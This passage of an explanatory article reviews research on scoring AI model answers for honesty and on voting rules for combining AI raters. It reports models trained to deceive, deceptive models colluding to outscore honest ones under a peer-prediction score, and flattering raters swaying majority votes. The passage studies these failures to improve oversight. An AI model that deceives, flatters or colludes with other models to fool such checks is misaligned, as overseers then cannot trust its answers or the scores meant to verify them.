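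*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a different score that suits long written answers. A third model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another model's answer. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the model whose answer the expert read scores log(0.5/0.2), or 0.92. The idea is that an honest, informative answer helps the expert predict what others will write. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then recovered most of the lost accuracy with this score, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters.

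The score can fail when deceptive models act together. In a test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the four were deceptive. Results were better with a much smaller expert, though mixed when three models were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, but their theorems do not cover collusion. The score's correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, so it is least dependable in some of the areas where answers are hardest to check.

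### Predictions inferred from AI raters

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies the surprisingly popular rule to AI models without asking them for predictions. Instead, it infers the predictions from how often each pair of models agrees on other questions. In a simulation with two options and four models with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the rule was 79.9% accurate, compared with 85.1% for a majority vote and 90.5% for an inverse version of the rule.

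With two options, both rules amount to weighted votes. The original rule gives less weight to models that usually agree with the others, and the inverse rule gives them more. In the simulation, the models made errors independently, so those that agreed most with the others were the most accurate. On three real datasets, the inverse rule improved on a majority vote by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

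This only partly tests the original idea. Ai and colleagues shuffle the answer labels and use only average rates of agreement, so the predictions they infer can't reflect that a particular wrong answer is tempting. In the Philadelphia example, the expectation that others would choose the tempting wrong answer revealed the truth. Asking AI raters directly how other models will answer might work better.

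Real models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared errors are more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

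Shared bias can reverse the ranking of the two rules. In the earlier example, seven raters approve exactly the flattering answers and the other three are honest. A majority vote and the inverse rule both follow the seven and are right half the time. The original rule reduces each flatterer's weight to 0.33 and each honest rater's to 0.86. The three honest raters then outvote the seven whenever all three agree, which raises accuracy to 86%.
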